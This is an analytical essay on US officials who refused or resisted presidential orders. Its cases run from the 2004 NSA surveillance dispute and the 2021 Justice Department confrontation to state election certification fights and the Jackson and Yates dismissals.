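For two years nobody at the Justice Department objected to the NSA's surveillance program, partly because almost nobody there knew about it. John Yoo worked in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows. He wrote the legal opinions on the program alone, without his supervisor's knowledge. After Yoo left in May 2003, Patrick Philbin took over his role, and Jack Goldsmith became head of the office that October. They found that Yoo had misdescribed what the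 NSA was collecting. He had also ignored a clause in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 that lets a president wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. The clause implied that the act applied in wartime, but Yoo had assumed it did not.

Their main objection concerned bulk internet metadata. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet ‘metadata’ logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*, the government had relied on a theory that the NSA legally "acquired" a record only when an analyst picked it out to read, not when the agency collected it. The ABA Journal's *Justice officials threatened mass resignation over retroactive approval of NSA program* reports that Bush had authorised the collection only where one party was abroad or the message had a link to terrorism, but that the NSA was apparently collecting purely domestic records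 too.

Before they refused, Goldsmith and Philbin warned White House officials in December 2003 that the programme might not be able to continue in its current form. Goldsmith still advised Ashcroft to sign the December and January renewals, because he had not yet concluded that the programme itself was illegal.

### The first three weeks of March 2004

James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, came to share their doubts. He discussed them with Ashcroft over lunch on 4 March, and Ashcroft agreed. Three hours later Ashcroft fell seriously ill with pancreatitis, which left Comey as acting attorney general. The current authorisation was due to expire on 11 March.

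On 6 March, Goldsmith and Philbin told Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, that some of the collection had to stop. Gonzales and Addington disagreed. On 9 March Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension, hoping that Ashcroft would recover enough to sign, and Goldsmith would not recommend one. Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he was putting thousands of lives at risk, but Comey would not certify the programme unless it changed. At another meeting that day, Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew it without the department. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, replied that he "could have a problem with that".

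On the evening of 10 March, Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey heard that they were coming and got there first, with Goldsmith and Philbin close behind. Ashcroft, who was in intensive care, told the visitors what he thought was wrong with the programme. He then said that his opinion did not matter, because Comey was the attorney general. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

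Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. In the new text, Bush claimed that his powers as commander in chief overrode the 1978 act. Addington had asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether his agency would continue without the Justice Department's approval. Hayden consulted his senior staff and agreed, so Comey's refusal to sign did not interrupt the collection. Hayden later said that congressional leaders had supported continuing, that the department had approved the programme for two and a half years, and that his own lawyers considered it legal. Some of those leaders, including Nancy Pelosi, have denied that they agreed.

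The threat to resign came next. The Justice Department's volume of the *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP* (2009) reconstructs it from interviews and from notes that several participants kept at the time. Comey drafted a resignation letter and later named eight other officials he believed were ready to resign, including Goldsmith, Philbin and Mueller. Ashcroft's chief of staff, David Ayres, asked Comey to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. Daniel Levin, a senior adviser to Ashcroft, gave Comey a signed resignation letter to use however he liked. At about 1:30 in the morning on 12 March, Mueller wrote a letter by hand in which he withdrew the FBI from the programme and said he would have to resign if Bush ordered the bureau to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general.

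Later that morning, after a routine briefing, Bush took Comey aside for about 15 minutes. He complained that he was hearing about the problem at the last minute, and Comey answered that his staff had known for weeks. Bush asked for time until 6 May to get a new law from Congress. Comey still refused to sign and told Bush that Mueller was about to resign. Bush then told Mueller that he did not want him to go and that he should work with Comey to put the programme on a legal footing, and the resignations did not happen.

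The programme continued unchanged in the meantime. Comey decided that same day to keep the FBI and the department's lawyers in it, relying on Goldsmith's advice that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch. Officials who thought part of the surveillance lacked a legal basis therefore helped keep it going for another two weeks.

On 16 March, Comey put the department's conclusions in writing, partly so historians would find them. Gonzales wrote back that the president had already settled the legal question. But he called Mueller to ask whether he would resign if Bush went ahead regardless, and Mueller said he would seriously consider it. The next day Bush decided to end the disputed collection. He signed the change on 19 March, giving the NSA a week to stop and to block access to the internet records it already held, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

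### What ended and what continued

The NSA lost access to its bulk internet metadata on 26 March 2004 and began collecting it again 110 days later, on 14 July, when Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the surveillance court signed an order allowing the collection. In a draft report quoted in emptywheel's *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), the NSA's inspector general wrote that the order gave the agency "essentially" the authority it had before.

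The order set some new limits. It specified which data links the NSA could tap and restricted who could use the records. The government had proposed giving access to ten analysts, who would need a senior official's approval for each search. The order ran for 90 days, and each application to renew it had to report on new searches, as Elizabeth Homan explains in a summary of the case. The court later found that the NSA had broken its own proposed limits, starting on the day of the first order, but let the collection continue.

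The rest of the programme continued under the president's authority. On 6 May 2004 Goldsmith completed a 108-page opinion defending it. He argued that when Congress authorised force against those responsible for the 2001 attacks, it also expressly authorised targeted surveillance of al-Qaeda and its affiliates. The New York Times exposed part of the programme in December 2005. The bulk collection of telephone records came under court orders in May 2006, and the interception of calls and emails did so in January 2007.

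The episode needs more than one code. Comey's refusal to certify the programme counts as "carried out by others", because Gonzales signed instead. The threatened resignations are best coded "delayed or narrowed", because the NSA was collecting internet metadata in bulk again within four months, this time under a judge's supervision. That supervision was a real gain, and there is a case for "stopped", since the agency never again collected the metadata in bulk on the president's authority alone. No court had ruled the original collection unlawful. The Justice Department's lawyers could find no legal basis for it, but the White House disagreed.

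Gonzales disputes that the resignations caused Bush's decision. He first told the department's inspector general that he could not say whether they had affected it. After reading a draft of the findings, he said the resignations were not the reason and declined to say more, citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep advice confidential. The inspector general could not interview anyone else at the White House who might have settled the matter.

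The timing makes Gonzales's denial hard to accept. Bush softened within minutes of hearing that Mueller would leave, and he made his final decision the day after Gonzales had again asked Mueller about resigning. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that the prospect of a mass resignation had reminded him of the Saturday Night Massacre, and that he feared the programme would become public.

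Bush may also have changed his mind because he heard the objections first-hand. Washingtonian's *Blissful Ignorance* (2010), a commentary on his memoir, reports his claim that for a week he did not know Ashcroft was in hospital or had concluded that the programme was breaking the law. But Bush already knew about the dispute when he signed the renewal on 11 March, because he had sent Gonzales and Card to the hospital the night before. New information is therefore unlikely to fully explain his change of mind.

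Kollar-Kotelly gave him another reason to compromise. On 14 March she learned that the latest renewal lacked the attorney general's certification. She meant to keep anything derived from the programme out of the warrant applications that came before her. Government lawyers thought this would have "virtually crippled" surveillance warrants in terrorism cases. Comey and Mueller had more leverage because a judge was also resisting, as Ingber's account of bureaucratic resistance would predict.

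### McGahn and the Mueller inquiry

In May 2017 Mueller was appointed special counsel to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election and any coordination with Trump's campaign. His 2019 report found that Trump's efforts to influence the investigation had mostly failed, largely because the people around him "declined to carry out orders or accede to his requests" (quoted in Pfiffner 2022, *President Trump and the Shallow State*).

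Donald McGahn, the White House counsel, is the clearest case. In June 2017 Trump told him more than once to have Special Counsel Robert Mueller removed. McGahn's task was only to pass the order to Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein, who had the authority to decide because Attorney General Jeff Sessions had recused himself from the Russia investigation. McGahn did not pass it on, and he prepared to resign. When newspapers reported this in early 2018, Trump wanted him to create a record stating that he had never received such an order, and McGahn refused. He stayed in his post until that autumn, and Mueller finished his investigation.

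I would cautiously code the attempt to remove Mueller as stopped. Trump may not have been fully determined to remove him, since he could have called Rosenstein himself or sent someone else. Trump has also denied telling McGahn to fire Mueller. Mueller did not decide whether Trump's conduct was a crime, and William Barr, who had replaced Sessions as attorney general, concluded that the evidence did not establish one.

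Other aides did not do what Trump wanted. Reince Priebus, his first chief of staff, agreed to get Sessions to resign but did not follow through. Trump wanted K. T. McFarland, a national security official, to write an email saying that he had not directed his adviser Michael Flynn to discuss sanctions with the Russian ambassador. She declined and wrote a memo for the files explaining why. But Trump did dismiss Comey, by then director of the FBI, which he could do with a letter he signed himself.

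### Resistance from political appointees

Pfiffner argues that Trump's own appointees resisted him to a degree without precedent in the modern presidency, and did so more openly and effectively than the career officials Trump often accused of obstructing him as a "deep state." The cases Pfiffner cites had very different outcomes.

| What Trump wanted | What his appointees did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
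| To leave the Paris climate agreement, 2017 | An aide took the draft announcement off his desk | The United States withdrew later |
| To end a trade agreement with South Korea, 2017 | An adviser removed the letter, and aides did not prepare another | The defence secretary talked him out of it |
| A top-level security clearance for his son-in-law, 2018 | Two senior aides recorded their objections in memos | They complied |
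| Mass arrests of immigrants in major cities, 2019 | The homeland security secretary and a senior immigration official refused | He replaced them both |
| Missile strikes on drug laboratories in Mexico, 2020 | The defence secretary said this would break international law | No strike took place |
| Federal seizure of voting machines, 2020 | The acting homeland security secretary said he had no authority | No seizure took place |

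Only the last two rows involve officials who said the action would be illegal or beyond their powers, and in both cases Trump had raised the idea without formally ordering it. The homeland security officials objected that the arrests were badly planned, not that they were illegal. Most of the proposals in the other rows were lawful, even if unwise. An aide who takes a letter off the president's desk to stop him from signing it is obstructing an elected leader, and may do the same to a better president.

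Some of the episodes can also be interpreted differently. Pfiffner treats the military's response to Trump's 2017 announcement about transgender troops as deliberate delay, whereas Ingber thinks the officers were waiting for a proper order. The delay gave opponents time to sue, but the Supreme Court allowed the policy to take effect in 2019. Many of Pfiffner's details come from Bob Woodward's books and officials' memoirs, and former officials have an obvious interest in being remembered as the people who restrained Trump.

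Pfiffner studied appointees, so he did not count how often career officials refused. His evidence shows that appointees' resistance was the most visible, but not that they resisted more than career officials did. Presidents give their orders to the people they meet, who are nearly all appointees, and Woodward's books are unlikely to mention a clerk who quietly delays a file for a month.

Career officials may also resist by staying in their jobs. James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that applied for surveillance warrants, considered resigning in March 2004. He stayed, partly because his career status protected him from dismissal for a time. He also wanted to shield the lawyers who worked for him and preserve the government's relationship with the surveillance court. An appointee gives up less by threatening to resign because he has no such protection to lose.

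### The Oval Office on 3 January 2021

After losing the November 2020 election, Trump pressed the Justice Department to support his false claims of fraud. Attorney General William Barr had the department investigate the claims and told Trump on 1 December that it had found no fraud large enough to change the result. Barr left before Christmas, and his deputy, Jeffrey Rosen, became acting attorney general. On 27 December Rosen told Trump that the department could not change the outcome. According to notes taken by Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, Trump replied that they should "just say the election was corrupt" and leave the rest to him and his allies in Congress.

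Jeffrey Clark, who was running the department's civil division, was willing to help. On 28 December he sent Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to Georgia's leaders. It said the department had taken notice of irregularities in the election and recommended a special session of the state legislature to consider appointing new electors, the people who formally cast a state's votes for president. Clark proposed similar letters to other states. Rosen and Donoghue rejected the idea. Clark then revealed that Trump had offered him Rosen's job, and implied he would turn it down if Rosen sent the letter.

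Trump called the rivals to the Oval Office on the evening of 3 January, three days before Congress was due to count the electoral votes. The House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol found that White House telephone logs for that afternoon already listed Clark as acting attorney general. Clark held a Senate-confirmed post, so Trump could have given him the job immediately.

As Pfiffner recounts from a Senate Judiciary Committee staff report, Trump opened the meeting by saying that Rosen was not going to do anything to overturn the election. Rosen said he would not send the letter, because there was no evidence to support it. Donoghue, who had polled the department's senior leaders by telephone before the meeting, told Trump that he and seven assistant attorneys general, all Trump appointees, would resign if Clark took over. Pat Cipollone, who had succeeded McGahn as White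 House counsel, called Clark's proposal a "murder-suicide pact" and said that he and his deputy, Patrick Philbin, would resign too. Philbin had been ready to resign over the surveillance programme 17 years earlier.

According to testimony the House committee heard in 2022, Steven Engel, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, added that nobody would pay attention to the letter, because the story would be that Trump had gone through two attorneys general before finding someone to sign it. He also warned that Clark would be "leading a graveyard". At the end of the meeting Trump decided to keep Rosen.

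This case meets the conditions for "stopped". Trump was considering the plan, heard the threat in person and dropped it at the same meeting. Clark's letter never went out, and Trump left office 17 days later without reviving the plan. However, the officials stopped only one scheme within the wider effort to overturn the election. Georgia's governor had already declined to call a special session, so the letter might have achieved little. Trump also kept pressing Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes on 6 January. Pence refused, and Trump could not dismiss him because he was an elected official.

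No court ruled on whether Clark's letter would have been unlawful. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Trump was immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials, including the threat to replace Rosen. Clark has argued that the letter was a confidential draft that his superiors rejected. In July 2025, the board that reviews misconduct cases against lawyers in Washington recommended disbarring him for attempted dishonesty. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals makes the final decision.

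### Why the joint threats worked

| | March 2004 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What the president needed | Continuing work by the FBI and government lawyers | A letter that states would believe |
| Who was willing to sign | The White House counsel, who did so | The head of the civil division |
| Who threatened to leave | Senior Justice Department officials and the FBI director | Senior Justice Department officials and two White House lawyers |
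| The next deadline | 6 May, when the renewal expired | 6 January, when Congress counted the votes |
| Outcome | Delayed or narrowed | Stopped |

In both cases the president already had someone who would sign, so an ordinary refusal would not have been enough. The threat to resign worked because the president needed more than a signature. Bush could renew the programme without Comey, but he needed the FBI to follow up its leads and Justice Department lawyers to persuade the surveillance court that their warrant applications were sound. Trump wanted a letter that carried the department's credibility, and it would have carried very little if the department's leaders had just resigned.

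A joint threat to resign also makes it harder to find a successor. In 1973 Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged Bork to stay, which made it easier for Nixon to have the special prosecutor fired. In 2021 Trump knew in advance that most of the officials next in line would resign too. He could have filled those posts eventually, but Congress was due to count the electoral votes in three days.

Bush had more time, but he was running for re-election that November and wanted to keep the programme secret. Goldsmith recalled widespread concern in the department that resignations would "spark a panic" and lead to its exposure. Even if the officials leaked nothing, the president had reason to worry about publicity, because reporters would have asked why the attorney general, his deputy and the FBI director had all left in the same week.

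The leader also has to hear the threat of resignation and take it seriously. Card had already heard rumours of mass resignations on the night of 10 March 2004, and Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway. He relented only after speaking to Comey and Mueller himself. In 2021 Trump asked Donoghue directly what he would do if Clark replaced Rosen. These officials could deliver the message in person because they were senior appointees. Career lawyers might have found it harder to get a meeting, even in large numbers. A president also could not easily dismiss these appointees as partisan enemies, because he had chosen most of them himself.

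Both presidents could also retreat without giving up their larger aim. Bush kept most of the surveillance and soon got a judge to authorize the rest. Trump still hoped that Pence would help him. A president who believed that the officials were blocking his last chance might have let them resign.

### Disputed motives and memories

The officials who resisted in 2004 had different reasons. Levin was not certain that Goldsmith was right about the law, but he thought the White House's conduct at the hospital was outrageous and was willing to resign over that alone. Philbin was also angry that Bush's aides had tried to "strong-arm the guy on morphine". The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, was ready to resign too, and said that the bureau cared more about the rule of law than about privacy. If Gonzales and Card had stayed away from the hospital, fewer people might have been prepared to resign.

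Comey's account sometimes differs from other people's. He said Paul Clement, a senior government lawyer, agreed with Goldsmith's analysis "one hundred percent", but a later head of the Office of Legal Counsel said Clement had given it only a limited review and found it reasonable. Comey also said Gonzales had apologised to Ashcroft. Gonzales told the inspector general that he regretted the hospital visit but had not apologised, because the president had sent him.

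Most of the evidence about 2021 comes from the men who threatened to resign, though Donoghue's notes from the time support parts of their account. Clark declined to answer the House committee's questions, citing his right not to incriminate himself. Trump clearly backed down, but his reasons are known mainly from those who opposed him at the meeting.

It is also unclear how many people would have carried out their threats to resign. Comey listed Baker among those prepared to leave in 2004, although Baker told investigators he had decided to stay. Goldsmith was still "on the fence" several days after drafting his letter. Bush had no way of knowing this when he chose not to test the threats.

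## State election officials and the 2020 US presidential result

Trump wanted a Justice Department letter to Georgia because he could not order the state to change its result. State and county officials run US presidential elections, and a president can neither command nor dismiss them. After losing in November 2020, he asked many of them for help anyway. *I Just Want to Find 11,780 Votes* (2022), a chapter of the House Select Committee's final report on the Capitol attack, estimates that Trump and his inner circle contacted, pressured or publicly condemned state legislators and election officials at least 200 times in two months. These were requests, often backed by threats, so "refusal" here means turning down a request rather than an order.

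### From the county count to Congress

After election day, county officials check the count, a process called the canvass, and a local board certifies the totals. State officials add up the county totals and certify the statewide result. The governor then signs a certificate naming the winner's electors, who meet in December to cast the state's electoral votes. Congress counts those votes on 6 January, with the vice president presiding.

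| Step | Who acts | What a refusal could do | Remedy in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| County certification | A local board | Hold up the state's total | A court order, or in some states a takeover by state officials |
| State certification | A state board or the secretary of state | Delay the naming of electors | A court order |
| Certificate of electors | The governor | Leave the winner's electors without official backing | Probably a court order |
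| Count in Congress | The vice president and both chambers | Leave the country without an agreed winner | None that anyone had tested |

Courts can step in at the earlier stages because the law gives certifying officials almost no choice. *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026), a guide from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, explains that state laws have treated certification as mandatory for more than a century. If an official refuses, a candidate, a state official or sometimes an ordinary voter can ask a court for a writ of mandamus, an order to perform a legal duty.

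Trump also needed help reversing the results in at least three close states. Joe Biden had won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232, and a candidate needed 270. If Georgia had switched its 16 votes to Trump, Biden would still have had 290. Switching Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin would have produced a tie. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president with one vote per state delegation, and Republicans controlled most delegations.

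### Michigan's canvassers

Wayne County, which includes Detroit, had a canvassing board of two Republicans and two Democrats. On 17 November the Republicans, Monica Palmer and William Hartmann, voted against certifying the result, which blocked certification. After a short break they changed their minds and voted to certify. About twenty minutes later, Trump and Ronna McDaniel, who chaired the Republican National Committee, called them.

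Palmer told the Select Committee that Trump had called because he was concerned for her safety. The Detroit News reported in 2023 that, on recordings of the call, Trump urged the two canvassers not to sign the certification papers and McDaniel promised them lawyers. By the next evening both had signed affidavits trying to withdraw their votes, but the affidavits had no legal effect.

If Palmer and Hartmann had held out, Michigan law would have let the state board finish the county's canvass. The vote of Aaron Van Langevelde, one of two Republicans on the four-member state board, would then have mattered more. When the board met on 23 November, its two Democrats needed a Republican vote to certify. The other Republican, Norman Shinkle, abstained. PBS's *Watch live Michigan Board of Canvassers reviews election results* reports that Van Langevelde said the board had a clear duty to certify on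 the basis of the returns. He voted with the Democrats. Biden had won the state by more than 154,000 votes, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan certifies Nov. 3 election results in 3-0 vote* (2020).

Van Langevelde later recalled that political leaders had urged the board to withhold certification over unproven fraud claims, although it had no legal power to do so (quoted in States United Democracy Center, *The January 6 Hearings*, 2022). In a memo for the meeting, the same advocacy group had explained that the state board could not look behind the county returns, and that once the board had determined the result, the governor had to certify the winner's electors (States United Democracy Center, 2020).

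If Van Langevelde had abstained too, a Michigan court would probably have ordered the board to certify, with three weeks left before the electors met. Michigan's Republican legislative leaders probably would not have exploited the deadlock either. When they met Trump at the White House on 20 November, the Senate leader, Mike Shirkey, told him he had lost and said he would not break Michigan law. Van Langevelde's vote is best coded as "stopped", though it probably prevented only a delay of days or weeks.

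### The call to Georgia

Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, had avoided Trump's calls because Trump's campaign was suing him. Trump tried to reach him at least 18 times before they spoke on 2 January 2021. On the call, Trump asked Raffensperger to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin. He also suggested that Raffensperger and his lawyer, Ryan Germany, were covering up a crime, and called this "a big risk to you". For more than an hour, Raffensperger and his staff explained why the fraud claims were wrong and offered Trump no votes.

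By then Raffensperger had little power to change the outcome. Georgia had recounted its ballots by hand and certified the result, and its electors had voted on 14 December. He had no lawful procedure for adding votes. If he had announced a new total, opponents would have sued immediately, and a new certificate would have needed the signature of Governor Brian Kemp, who had already refused to call a special session. A false total would mainly have given Trump's supporters in Congress another reason to object to Georgia's votes.

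Raffensperger's decision to certify in November probably mattered more than his refusal to change the result during Trump's January phone call, because the electors had not yet voted. Trump was already attacking him in public. If he had refused to certify, Biden's supporters would have had to go to court in the middle of the process, and other Republican officials might have found it easier to do the same as him.

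### Arizona

Maricopa County, home to most of Arizona's voters, had a board of supervisors with four Republicans and one Democrat. On 20 November, the day state law required the supervisors to certify the results, the state Republican chair, Kelli Ward, asked two of them to delay. The board questioned staff for about two hours and then certified unanimously. Clint Hickman, its chairman, later ignored two calls from the White House switchboard. If the supervisors had delayed, a court could have ordered them to certify, as a court did in 2022 when another Arizona county board missed its deadline.

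Trump and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani asked Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of the Arizona House, to hold a hearing on fraud so that the legislature could replace Biden's electors with Trump's. Bowers asked for evidence, which they never provided, and told them he would not break his oath. On 4 January another Trump lawyer, John Eastman, urged him to hold a vote to decertify the electors and "let the court sort it out", but Bowers refused again.

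Bowers could not recall the legislature by himself, and the state Senate would also have had to agree. But his support might have given Trump a second set of electors backed by at least one chamber. Republicans in seven states had signed certificates for Trump in December, but no state authority had endorsed any of them. Even an endorsed set would have faced a large obstacle in Congress, because under an 1887 law, the certificate signed by the governor prevailed if the House and Senate disagreed about rival certificates. Democrats controlled the House, and Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, had silenced a call from Trump while signing the certificate for Biden.

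### The vice president

Eastman's plan was for Vice President Mike Pence, as presiding officer, to get around that law by either setting aside the votes of disputed states or pausing the count while their legislatures reconsidered. Pence told Trump repeatedly that he had no such power, and on 6 January he published a letter saying so. A crowd of Trump's supporters then stormed the Capitol. Congress returned that night and finished counting early the next morning.

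The effect of Pence's refusal is the hardest to judge. If he had agreed, the House would almost certainly have rejected his ruling, but nobody knew whether the courts would hear the dispute. Pence's lawyer, Greg Jacob, testified that Eastman had conceded the Supreme Court would reject the theory unanimously if it took the case. Jacob feared that judges would stay out and that people would settle the matter in the streets. Trump's term would still have ended at noon on 20 January, with no agreed successor. Pence's refusal also counts as "stopped", and unlike the canvassers, he had no court or superior ready to correct him.

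The Select Committee argues that the scheme might have worked if enough state officials had gone along, and that the effort to win over state legislators failed "only barely". This seems to overstate how close the effort came in the legislatures, since none voted to replace its electors. The argument is more reasonable for the scheme as a whole, because agreement in several states would have made it much easier for Pence to claim that the result was in doubt.

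Whether Trump broke the law by making these requests remains disputed. In a 2022 ruling on access to Eastman's emails, federal judge David Carter found it more likely than not that Trump had illegally tried to obstruct Congress. Trump denies any wrongdoing. Prosecutors dropped the federal case after he won the 2024 election, and the Georgia case ended in 2025 without a trial.

Congress removed much of the uncertainty in December 2022 by passing a law that defines the vice president's role as purely ceremonial and requires a fifth of each chamber's members to support an objection before Congress considers it. Derek Muller, a law professor who studies elections, explained in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Congress must also give full effect to a certification that a court has issued.

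### Why so many refused

Trump could not replace these officials as Nixon had replaced Richardson. State law also specified exactly what most of them had to do and by what date. Hickman's board could refuse Trump simply by carrying out its normal duties, while helping him would have meant breaking a clear legal deadline.

The courts had also ruled against Trump and his supporters more than 60 times, according to the January 6 Select Committee's *Executive Summary*. Officials could expect judges to back them if they refused and overrule them if they complied. Ingber's view that resistance gets its strength from other institutions fits state election officials better than any group in the federal government.

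Answering to voters had drawbacks as well as advantages for these officials, most of whom were Republicans whose supporters believed Trump. Michigan Republicans did not nominate Van Langevelde for another term. Bowers lost a primary election for the state senate in 2022, but Raffensperger won his primary that year. Kim Ward, the Republican leader in Pennsylvania's senate, said that if she had opposed a letter urging Congress to reject the state's electoral votes, "I'd get my house bombed tonight".

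Many other politicians did help. More than 100 state legislators from five states signed a letter asking Pence to delay the count. Bryan Cutler, the speaker of Pennsylvania's House, told Trump that the legislature could not appoint new electors, but then signed the letter that Ward had been afraid to oppose. He later said he was worried about election procedures, not fraud. Signing such letters had no direct legal effect and carried little legal risk, whereas the officials who could have altered a result had lawyers telling them it would be illegal. The refusals by Raffensperger and Bowers therefore do not show that most Republican officials would have refused with the same powers.

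### Refusing to certify lawful results

Since 2020, by contrast, some local officials have refused to certify results that nobody had shown to be wrong. Protect Democracy counts dozens who refused or threatened to refuse after the 2020 election, and says the attempts continued through 2024.

| Place and year | What officials did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Otero County, New Mexico, 2022 | Refused to certify a primary | The state supreme court ordered them to |
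| Cochise County, Arizona, 2022 | Let the legal deadline pass | A judge ordered them to certify |
| Surry County, North Carolina, 2022 | Two board members protested against certification | The state elections board removed both in 2023 |
| Washoe County, Nevada, 2024 | Refused to accept two recounts | A lawsuit and a prosecutor's letter changed their votes |
| Waynesboro, Virginia, 2024 | Said before the election that they might refuse | A judge ruled that they had to certify |

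The Otero commissioners had general doubts about the election but no evidence of fraud. In *Certifying Election Results* (2026), Muller compares a certifying official to a worker who fits windscreen wipers on a car assembly line. The worker can stop the line if a car arrives without doors, but does not take the engine apart, because someone else has already checked it. Similarly, an official may pause certification if one county's results are missing, but may not reopen every decision others made during the count.

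In Arizona, the attorney general prosecuted two county officials who had voted against certifying. So far, every official who received a court order to certify has promptly obeyed it. If one refused, many state courts could appoint someone else to certify, so a judge would not have to rely on contempt fines, which Parrillo found higher courts reluctant to allow against federal agencies.

These cases are also the best evidence about what would have happened in 2020 if a county board had sided with Trump. The Otero and Cochise refusals each lasted only a few days, but no sitting president was encouraging those officials, and no allied legislature was looking for a reason to replace the state's electors.

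Several states have responded by making it clearer that certifying officials have no choice. Michigan's constitution now calls certification a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" (Protect Democracy, 2026). The drawback is that even a canvasser who suspects real fraud cannot block the result and has to rely on audits, recounts and lawsuits, though these are better ways to test such a claim than one board member's doubts.

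After the midterm elections of November 2026, Republicans in six Colorado counties declined to certify the results. Robinson (2026) reports in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* that the refusals made no difference because the secretary of state had certified the statewide result on 27 November. David Brown, a Republican in Boulder County, complained that he could not examine matters such as software security, but said he was not claiming to have evidence of wrongdoing.

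### Threats and departures

Officials who refused Trump in 2020 initially kept their posts but lost much of their privacy. After Trump attacked Al Schmidt, a Republican who helped run Philadelphia's elections, Schmidt received threats that named his relatives and included his address and pictures of his home. Giuliani falsely accused two Georgia election workers, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, of rigging the count. Trump repeated the accusation and mentioned Freeman 18 times in his call to Raffensperger. A jury later ordered Giuliani to pay the two women $148 million.

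In a 2024 survey by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, 38% of local election officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. Many officials have also left their jobs, but threats are only part of the reason. Joshua Ferrer, Daniel Thompson and Rachel Orey found in a 2024 study for the Bipartisan Policy Center that about 39% of the chief local officials in office in 2018 had left by 2022. The figure from 2000 to 2004 was 28%, and turnover was rising well before Trump disputed an election.

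### The 2026 midterms

During Trump's second term, the federal government put more formal pressure on election officials. In July 2026 the Justice Department warned officials in all 50 states that they could face criminal charges for knowingly letting noncitizens vote. On 13 October it demanded that California and Los Angeles County set aside the ballots of about 20,000 registered voters who it believed were probably not citizens. Both refused, and the department sued them (Cameron 2026, *Trump DOJ blocked nationwide from threatening election officials*). Armed federal officers delivered some of the department's letters.

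A federal judge rejected the California demand on 28 October, citing a "pattern of attempted election interference" (Sabalow 2026, *Federal judge cites 'attempted election interference'; rejects setting aside California ballots*). An appeals court turned down the department's emergency request two days later. The same day, another federal judge, Trina Thompson, temporarily barred the government from threatening to prosecute election workers for counting ballots lawfully. She found that the threats probably broke the Voting Rights Act, but did not make a final ruling.

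Pantazi (2026), in *Judge blocks DOJ from threatening election workers before midterms*, reports that federal prosecutors told Washington State to separate the ballots of more than 400 voters. Steve Hobbs, its secretary of state, replied that the list was unreliable and included US citizens. Two days after the election, a judge barred the Justice Department from putting further pressure on Washington's officials while they finished counting (Rivas, 2026, *Federal judge blocks Trump DOJ from interfering with Washington state's elections*). In Alaska, the department sued to delay certification if the Republican senator lost and votes for a candidate with a similar name to his could have changed the result. A federal judge dismissed the suit (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Trump Admin Attempt to Delay Certification if Peltola Wins*).

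The department said it was enforcing the ban on noncitizen voting and would not wait for a "more convenient time". Noncitizens are barred from voting in federal elections, but research finds that they rarely do.

California's refusal is best coded as "stopped", though judges deserve much of the credit. The officials still had to refuse first, because if they had quietly set the ballots aside, the department would have had no need to sue. They also had good reason to expect the courts to support them. Since May 2025 the department had filed 31 lawsuits for sensitive voter records, and judges had dismissed 27 of them, by Pantazi's count.

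Nobody outside the government knows how many officials received demands to set ballots aside, or whether any complied. On 29 October a judge in Washington, DC, ordered the Justice Department either to name every state where it had made such demands or to promise not to direct officials to refuse ballots, according to News From The States' *In a blizzard of lawsuits, Trump’s DOJ battles across the US* (2026). The refusals in California and Washington State became public because they led to open disputes. An election clerk frightened into setting aside a few dozen ballots might never have told anyone. Court filings described widespread anxiety in election offices as voting approached, according to Nissenbaum's *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (2026).

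## Dismissing and replacing officials who refuse

A president cannot dismiss California's election officials, so they could refuse the Justice Department in October 2026 without risking their jobs. Most senior federal officials lack this protection. If one refuses an order, the president can look for a successor who will carry it out, as Nixon did when Robert Bork agreed to dismiss Archibald Cox. Presidents were replacing reluctant officials this way before the United States had a merit-based civil service.

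### Jackson and the bank deposits

In 1833 President Andrew Jackson decided to stop keeping the government's money in the Second Bank of the United States, a largely private bank that he considered corrupt and hostile to him. The bank's charter, an act of Congress, gave that decision to the Treasury secretary and required him to give Congress his reasons. The secretary, Louis McLane, opposed the change. Jackson made him secretary of state and gave the Treasury to William Duane, a Philadelphia lawyer who disliked the bank.

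Duane would not move the deposits either. He argued that Congress had left the decision to the secretary, and that nothing justified acting before Congress met in December. He had promised to resign if he and Jackson could not agree, but then refused to. Jackson dismissed him on 23 September and appointed Roger Taney, the attorney general, who had encouraged the plan from the start. Within days Taney ordered that new government revenue go to state banks from 1 October.

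Jackson argued that the Constitution made him responsible for the whole executive branch, so a secretary had to use even his statutory powers as the president directed. In March 1834 the Senate censured Jackson for assuming powers that the Constitution and the laws did not give him, and in June it refused to confirm Taney as Treasury secretary. No court ruled on the matter. Duane's case is coded as "carried out by others". Taney had held the post for only nine months, without the Senate's consent, but the bank never got the government's business back.

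### Yates and the travel ban

Sally Yates, an Obama appointee, was running the Justice Department in January 2017 until the Senate could confirm Trump's attorney general. On 27 January Trump suspended entry to the United States for citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries. Three days later Yates told the department's lawyers not to defend the order in court, because she was not convinced that it was lawful. Trump dismissed her that evening. Her replacement, Dana Boente, a long-serving federal prosecutor, reversed her instruction the same night.

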